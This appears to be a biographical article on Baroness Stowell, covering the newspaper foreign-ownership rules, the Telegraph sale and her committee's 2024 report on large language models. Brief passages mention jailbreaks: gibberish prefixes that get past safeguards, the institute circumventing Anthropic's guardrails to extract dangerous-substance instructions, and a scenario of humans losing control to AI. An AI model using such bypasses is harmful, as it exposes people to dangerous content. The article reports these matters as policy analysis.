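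The exemption was not yet in regulations when Labour won the July 2024 election. In May 2025 the Labour government proposed a 15% limit instead. Under the terms in UK Parliament's *Media Mergers Legislation* (2025), the investor would have no right to appoint or remove directors or to influence the paper's policy. Foreign governments still could not hold shares themselves.

The draft made the serious mistake of applying the 15% limit to each state separately, so funds from four countries could together have owned 60% of a newspaper. Stowell said she had advised ministers in May to withdraw the regulations and start again. Ministers took two months to respond and then proposed to correct the first set of regulations with a second.

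Lord Fox, a Liberal Democrat, tried to block the first set of regulations on 22 July, in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Enterprise Act 2002 (Mergers Involving Newspaper Enterprises and Foreign Powers) Regulations 2025* (2025). Opponents pointed out that only four organisations had answered the government's consultation, three of them from parts of the press that were probably looking for foreign investors. They asked why a foreign fund would pay more than anyone else for a struggling newspaper unless it wanted influence. Lord Clement-Jones, another Liberal Democrat, added that Australia's threshold was 5% and that nobody could reliably tell whether a "passive" investor was staying passive.

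Baroness Twycross, the minister, answered that the greater danger to newspapers was bankruptcy. Three publishers already accounted for more than 80% of national print sales, and local papers had cut their newsrooms to the minimum. Lord Black, the Telegraph's deputy chairman, supported the regulations for similar reasons. Lord Knight, a Labour peer, asked why an investor with 15% would seek influence if one with 5% would not. Clement-Jones replied that the larger stake would probably bring a board seat, but the regulations ruled that out.

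Stowell sided with the government on the cap. She acknowledged that it was not what ministers had promised in 2024, but said the finances of the press had worsened since then, partly because AI summaries were drawing readers away from news websites. She told the House that editorial independence was not enough if newspapers went out of business. She wanted a 15% limit for all states combined, and regular reports to Parliament on who had invested.

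She also recalled that she was the last minister the Lords had defeated on secondary legislation, over tax credits. This time she did not argue from convention, and said she would have supported Fox if she had thought he was right. That was wise, because she had recently voted for a fatal motion herself, against the Chagos Islands treaty, as a Conservative colleague reminded the House.

Fox lost by 267 to 155 (UK Parliament's *Enterprise Act 2002 (Mergers Involving Newspaper Enterprises and Foreign Powers) Regulations 2025* (2025)). The Conservative front bench supported the government, but 41 Conservative peers defied their whip to vote with Fox, according to Press Gazette's *Foreign state-owned investors cleared to hold 15% stake in UK newspapers*. Stowell had tabled a milder amendment regretting the flaws in the regulations, but she did not push it to a vote because the Liberal Democrats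 would not support it.

The second set reached the Lords on 2 December 2025 and gave her most of what she had asked for. Hansard's *Enterprise Act 2002 (Mergers Involving Newspaper Enterprises and Foreign Powers) (No. 2)* (2025) shows that the 15% became a combined limit, except that stakes of 5% or less in listed companies did not count towards it if they belonged to investors from other countries. A state-owned investor that took more than 5% directly had to tell the culture secretary within 14 days and publish the details. The government also promised to report to Parliament every six months. Stowell noted that the Enterprise Act gave ministers no power to make this a legal duty, and she wanted a future act to fix that.

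The ban on directors and voting influence addresses most of the formal objections to 15%, but it does much less about informal pressure. An editor who knows that a Gulf fund owns a seventh of the company may go easy on the Gulf without anyone asking, and no disclosure rule would reveal that. The higher limit also allowed IMI to take a stake. Under RedBird Capital's revised offer for the Telegraph, IMI would have kept up to 15%, using the main exemption from the ban on foreign state ownership that its own money had prompted. Stowell's bargain was defensible for the industry as a whole, but it gave up much of the protection she had welcomed in 2024.

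### Who owns the Telegraph now

RedBird Capital then dropped its bid, which Fox said left the country with "handmade regulation but no obvious client". Daily Mail and General Trust, the *Daily Mail*'s owner, offered £500 million. Stowell told the Lords in December that she hoped the sale would go through, and asked what ministers would do if the parties missed their deadline. Fox was more worried that one company would own two right-leaning national newspapers, and wanted Ofcom to examine the deal.

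In March 2026 Axel Springer, the German publisher of Politico and Business Insider, agreed to buy the Telegraph for £575 million, and it completed the purchase on 30 June (Tobitt (2026), in *Axel Springer promises 'AI-powered transformation' as it completes Telegraph deal*). The law did not prevent the sale because the ban covers foreign states, not foreign companies, a distinction Stowell had stressed from the start. Axel Springer promised to protect the paper's editorial independence. In October it planned to cut about 100 Telegraph jobs as part of an AI overhaul (Katz (2026), in *Axel Springer to Cut 100 Telegraph Jobs in AI Overhaul*).

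The sale slightly weakens the case for the 15% limit, since the *Telegraph* found a commercial buyer at a higher price than the *Mail*'s owner had offered. But the *Telegraph* is a famous title with a strong subscription business, and a struggling local paper may not attract the same interest. The three years without a settled owner were also harmful, and Stowell blamed much of the delay on the government.

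In October 2026 IMI attacked the "methodology, reasoning and conclusions" of Ofcom's critical report on its original bid, according to *Abu Dhabi's IMI rejects UK Ofcom report into Telegraph bid* (2026) in The National, which IMI owns.

### Since the chairmanship

On the day she left the chair, Stowell joined the Conduct Committee, which oversees the code of conduct for peers, and a temporary committee on the UK's engagement with space.

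She has kept up the committee's campaign against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation). In a typical case, a rich claimant sues a journalist or campaigner for libel or breach of privacy, expecting the legal costs to silence them whether or not the claim would succeed. In the April 2025 debate she asked why Labour would not bring in a general law against these lawsuits when it had been so vocal about them in opposition.

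She appears to have introduced a bill of her own, the Strategic Litigation Against Public Participation Bill, in June 2026, with help from the UK Anti-SLAPP Coalition and two media bodies. Westminster Brief's *Baroness Stowell of Beeston*, an index of her speeches, lists the speech presenting the bill under her name. The index sometimes lists other people's speeches as hers, including ministers' replies to her questions, so the attribution is likely but not certain.

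The same caution applies to two contributions on the government's 2026 media Green Paper, a consultation document proposing to give trusted news more prominence. In June the speaker said that trust in the BBC and other mainstream broadcasters varied between demographic groups. In September the speaker objected to the government defining which news counted as trusted. Both points fit what Stowell said about the BBC in April 2025. The September objection is strong, because a government that decides which news people see first has influence over the press without owning any of it.

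## The 2024 report on large language models and Stowell's views on AI

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. When the Lords debated advanced AI on 24 July 2023, Stowell said she had signed up to speak partly "because I thought I might learn something", according to Parallel Parliament's *11 Baroness Stowell of Beeston debates involving the Department for Science*. Seven weeks later her committee held the first hearing of its inquiry into LLMs. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) lists Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the government's AI taskforce, among the witnesses.

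The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024. The report drew on 41 expert witnesses and more than 900 pages of written evidence, and looked three years ahead. Members were optimistic overall. They compared LLMs to the invention of the internet and found no plausible evidence that mass unemployment was imminent. They thought governments could err by acting too early or too late. For example, an 1865 act required someone to walk in front of motorcars with a red flag, while drivers did not have to wear seatbelts until 1983, nearly a century after seatbelts were invented.

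### Had ministers become too narrow about safety?

The committee's main criticism was that government attention was "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". It based this on what ministers had done during 2023.

In March 2023 ministers published a White Paper that left AI to existing regulators, who would apply five principles, such as fairness and transparency, in their own sectors. They also announced a taskforce to build British AI capability and encourage safe adoption. In June the prime minister announced a global summit on AI safety. In July ministers disbanded the AI Council, which had advised on growth and adoption since 2019. In September they renamed the taskforce to stress its work on risk, and disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. After the November summit the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced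 models and is now called the AI Security Institute. Responsibility for getting the public sector to use AI stayed with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

The institute was to receive about £400 million by the end of the decade. Its budget for 2023–24 was £35.5 million, of which about 87% was capital spending.

Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the committee that the government had "pivoted" into a "tunnel of safety and security risks" and was neglecting its earlier work on skills and adoption. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit, said the summit's agenda reflected a narrow view of risk that big technology firms had largely shaped. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed, saying the rhetoric had changed but the work was still balanced. Hogarth argued that the national security problems were urgent and had to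 come before the opportunities. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, conceded that the government's "tone" had veered between innovation and risk, but said ministers had disbanded the two boards to be more agile.

McLean had the stronger argument on spending. The government had promised £1.4 billion for advanced computing in 2023 alone, more than three times what the institute would get over several years. The committee had a stronger case about advice, because ministers had disbanded two boards with a broad view of AI within about nine weeks. It therefore asked ministers to change their "political rhetoric and attention" and to appoint ethicists and social scientists as advisers to the institute.

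Members also argued that the UK could not lead on safety without a strong AI industry. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai told them that safety work often needs skills people learn by building commercial models. Later events only partly support this argument. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with early access to Mythos and Fable, two powerful models from the American company Anthropic (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The government's focus on safety had therefore given the UK some influence over models it did not build.

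### Who advises the government

The committee also worried about regulatory capture, in which a regulator or government comes to serve the firms it oversees, for example by writing rules that shut out their smaller rivals. Ministers needed outside experts, and most of the experts worked for or invested in AI companies.

Hogarth was the obvious example because he had invested heavily in the businesses his taskforce would deal with. He agreed to sell some holdings, but the department gave few details and set no deadline for confirming that he had done so. Stowell pursued this in letters to the department's top official. The committee found no link between his investments and the change in policy, and praised him for accepting a financial loss. It asked for a public statement within six months of any such appointment confirming that the conflicts had been dealt with. By November 2024 the department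 had published the conflicts of interest of its key senior figures, and Stowell welcomed this.

### The risk scale

To compare dangers, the committee borrowed a scale from the government's National Risk Register.

| Level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Up to 8 | Up to 17 | £1m to £10m |
| Limited | Up to 40 | Up to 80 | £10m to £100m |
| Moderate | Up to 200 | Up to 400 | £100m to £1bn |
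| Significant | Up to 1,000 | Up to 2,000 | £1bn to £10bn |
| Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Over £10bn |

The committee expected the most immediate security risks from large language models to be minor to moderate. Its members thought the models would make existing crimes easier and cheaper, but did not expect fundamentally new dangers at first. The risks they highlighted were cyber attacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse images and disinformation.

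Lyric Jain, who runs a company that counters disinformation, estimated that Russia's campaign around the 2016 US election cost at least $10 million and that a private individual could now generate similar material for $1,000. He also said that safeguards stopped only 15% of requests for such material. Jain's business benefits from fear of disinformation, and writing the material is only one part of an influence campaign, but even a much smaller fall in cost would have justified the committee's concern.

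The committee defined catastrophic risk as more than 1,000 UK deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage. It said a model might cause such a disaster by helping someone release a biological or chemical agent, powering a destructive cyber weapon, or failing suddenly while running something like the electricity grid. It judged such disasters "not likely within three years" but did not rule them out.

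McLean told the committee that risks of this kind, unlike pandemics, had no agreed warning signs. This weakens the committee's forecast, because without such signs "not likely" could only summarise what most witnesses believed. The committee recognised the gap and asked the institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of the routes to catastrophe and their warning signs.

### Compulsory tests

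The committee also supported AI safety measures, including mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models, and said that relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms would be "naïve". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had told members that developers were adding safeguards to finished systems when they should be designing safe ones. He said users could get past those safeguards by putting gibberish in front of a harmful question.

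The recommendation looks stronger now than it did in 2024. In the June 2026 exchange, a peer said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards on Anthropic's models before their launch, including to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released Fable anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have a legal power to delay or stop a launch. The minister replied that regulators in each sector were best placed to manage the risks. That September the government was still saying that existing regulators would oversee most AI "at the point of use" (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), which is too late to do much about a model that was dangerous when it was released.

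### Existential risk

The committee defined existential risk as a global threat to human life. In its basic scenario, governments and companies gradually hand important systems to AI that they no longer understand, and humans lose control.

Its witnesses disagreed about how likely this was. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, did not see a strong existential risk from LLMs. Russell thought LLMs were only "a piece of the puzzle" and could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, but he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this. The committee concluded that existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within a decade. In its summary, it called wider concerns about these risks "exaggerated".

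Calling the concern "exaggerated" went further than the evidence. British intelligence analysts conventionally use "highly likely" to mean a probability of roughly 80 to 90%. On that reading, the committee was allowing a 10 to 20% chance of a threat to all human life within ten years, which would be an enormous risk. It probably was not using the terms strictly, because it also called the risk a "remote chance", which means 5% or less on the same scale. But even a 5% chance would not make the concern exaggerated. The committee could more easily have defended its other argument, that ministers should not let a distant danger distract them from immediate ones.

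Members also hoped that concern about existential risk would decline as people understood the technology better, but in Parliament it has grown. By July 2026 more than 125 UK lawmakers were backing a campaign to recognise superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a threat to national and global security, according to Fortune (2026). In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to support a ban on it, and the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The committee misjudged how the debate would develop, though this does not show that the danger is greater, because lawmakers can be wrong about technology.

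### The government's reply

The Conservative government responded in spring 2024. Stowell later said it had taken up some of the committee's suggestions about a register of AI risks, but she was unhappy about copyright and competition.

On 2 May, as chair of the committee, she wrote to Michelle Donelan, the science secretary. The House of Lords' *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report* quotes the letter, which called the government's record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating". Stowell accused ministers of avoiding a contentious choice, and said their reluctance to act amounted to "a de facto endorsement of tech firms' practices". Her criticism was harsh but fair, because AI companies were already training their models on published work and every month without a decision favoured them.

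### What Stowell herself fears

Stowell's views are close to the committee's, but she puts more weight on competition. In July 2024 she said she feared the concentration of the AI market more than human extinction. She gave the fullest account of her views on 21 November 2024, when she opened the Lords debate on the report (Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024)).

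Stowell said that a few companies had come to dominate search and cloud computing and that the same was happening in AI. She expected most of the economic benefit to come from firms that build products on top of the big models, and did not want the models' owners to be able to "throttle" those firms. She criticised the Labour science secretary for suggesting that governments should treat technology companies like nation states, and asked for a promise that ministers would "deter bad behaviour by big tech companies, not defer to it".

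Stowell wanted better warning signs for biological attacks, destructive cyber weapons and failures of critical infrastructure, especially as AI systems became able to act on their own. But she said the greatest danger was "failing to seize the opportunities". She complained that Labour had cancelled a supercomputer in Edinburgh while France was spending 60% more on AI than the UK.

Lord Knight, a Labour member who joined the committee after it had finished the report, agreed that the government needed a more positive vision. But he said that AI could pose an extinction risk, as scientists and the heads of leading AI companies had acknowledged, and that superintelligent systems would be far more dangerous than current ones. He asked whether the flexible rules Stowell wanted should cover superintelligent systems.

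Stowell said that safety tests should apply only to "the largest and riskiest models". She argued that if the threshold were too low, start-ups would face costs that only the big companies could afford. Her position fits her worry about competition, since the tests would burden the firms she most wants to restrain.

The largest models may not be the riskiest. The committee found that people could already customise some openly available models in six hours for a few hundred dollars. After someone leaked a Meta model online, users reportedly turned it into hate speech chatbots within two weeks. Testing the original model would catch some of these dangers only if the testers considered how other people might modify it later.

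Stowell also preferred the UK's reliance on sector regulators to the EU's broader AI law. Some investors had told the committee that the EU law made them hesitate. But she said the British approach would work only if the regulators had enough money and power, and the committee had not been satisfied that they were ready. She had also drawn heavily on the report that March, when peers debated a bill from the Conservative Lord Holmes to create a new AI authority (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024)).

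### Copyright and the opt-out

Under an opt-out regime, AI firms may train on published work unless the owner has objected. Ministers liked the idea because it would give developers legal certainty while letting authors, musicians and newspapers refuse.

Stowell's objection in the November debate was mainly practical. A publisher could tell an AI company's web crawler, the program that collects text from websites, to stay away, but had no reliable way to check whether the company had obeyed. If it had not, the only remedy was a risky court case against a much richer opponent, probably for a small payout. She said she would be disappointed if the government proposed an opt-out without transparency rules and a way to enforce them.

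She did not rule out accepting an opt-out that had both. Other members were less willing to compromise. Baroness Featherstone, a Liberal Democrat, said it was "simply not acceptable" for creators to receive nothing when their work was the basis of such a profitable industry. Stowell's position was more useful in practice, because owners would need to know who had used their work under almost any system, including one based on paid licences.

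In December 2024 the government opened a consultation that favoured an opt-out combined with more transparency. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and film director, then tried to use the Data (Use and Access) Bill to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. Stowell supported her amendments. The Lords passed versions of them several times in 2025, but the Commons kept removing them. In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, Baroness Jones, the minister, repeats the government's "absolute commitment" to the creative sector while resisting Kidron's last attempt.

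The act became law in June 2025 without a duty to disclose. It required ministers to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on AI and copyright within nine months. They did so, but two years after Stowell's letter to Donelan, the government, now run by a different party, still had not made the choice. On 26 March 2026 Baroness Lloyd, the minister, told the Lords that "we have not as yet found a solution that will address all the concerns" (Parallel Parliament (2026)). She said the government would look at AI labelling, digital replicas of people and ways for creators to control their work online.

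### The scale-ups report

The last report from Stowell's time as chair was *AI and creative technology scaleups: less talk, more action*. A scaleup is a company that has survived its early years and is growing fast. The committee thought the UK was good at starting such companies, but was concerned that it often lost them to other countries, usually the US, when they needed large amounts of money.

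Stowell opened the Lords debate on the committee's report on AI and creative technologies on 13 June 2025, although she had stopped chairing the committee over four months earlier (Parallel Parliament's *AI and Creative Technologies (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2025)). The subject followed directly from the LLM inquiry. Jeremy Silver, who ran the innovation agency Digital Catapult, told members during that inquiry that the UK should try to keep ownership of its AI firms even if they expanded in America.

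### Anthropic's models and the test of 2026

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Mythos and Fable, after someone found a security flaw. One peer said the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. A minister told the Lords on 16 June that both models were unavailable worldwide, including in the US.

Stowell probably asked a Conservative-sounding question that day, which Westminster Brief's index lists under her name. It went into more technical detail than most. The speaker described Fable as "Mythos with guardrails" and asked whether ministers had checked with Anthropic that it was fixing the "jailbreak", a way of getting past those guardrails. The speaker was surprised that a company which talked so much about safety had seemed reluctant to act, and asked whether the US would lift its controls once the flaw was fixed. The minister said that the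 institute gave developers feedback, and declined to discuss American decisions.

The episode is a good test of the committee's 2024 judgment on cyber risk, which was that LLMs mainly made hacking cheaper and that tools for mass-producing powerful cyber weapons were limited. By June 2026 the government was taking precautions against particular models. According to Westminster Brief, the minister told peers that the institute had tested both models before launch, and that their possible risks, especially those of Mythos, had led the government to work with the National Cyber Security Centre on advice to companies and regulators.

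The committee's forecast of the damage has held up fairly well so far. The 2017 WannaCry attack cost the NHS £92 million, which is only "limited" on the committee's scale, and nobody has publicly blamed AI for a catastrophic cyber attack. The minister also said that many basic precautions still worked against the new models. But the committee's description of the technology soon became outdated, since a government would not withdraw a product worldwide just because it made phishing emails cheaper. The committee did warn, however, that capability could leap within three years and that nobody knew what signs would precede it.

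It was more clearly right about dependence on foreign companies. In 2024 it had warned that the UK might come to rely on a few overseas firms for a critical technology, and asked the government to consider commissioning its own LLM to run on secure British systems. The US later lifted some of the restrictions on Anthropic, but Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* used the episode to argue that decisions abroad could quickly cut off access to the most advanced AI. The UK's early access for testing had given it no control over such decisions.

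Lord Tarassenko, who advises the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that the national AI institute could lead a team to train a British model for millions of pounds. In 2023 the committee had heard a higher estimate of $40–100 million just to rent the computing power. The minister preferred to spend £1.6 billion on British AI companies and hardware, hoping to make the UK indispensable in parts of the industry. This may be the better investment, but it would not have given anyone in Britain a replacement for Mythos that week.

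Stowell returned to the subject on 23 July, in Kidron's debate on technology policy and national sovereignty. Lords Whips (2026) listed her as a speaker, and the index records her telling peers that she wanted "to concentrate on artificial intelligence". The new Burnham government had just abolished DSIT, the department to which the committee had addressed much of its advice (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*).

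Lord Holmes objected in *Digital and Technology Policy* that the AI Security Institute was now part of an office also responsible for increasing the government's use of AI. Ministers had separated testing from adoption in 2023, and the committee had complained that adoption was being neglected. Recombining them might help adoption, but it gives the people who test AI a reason to approve it.
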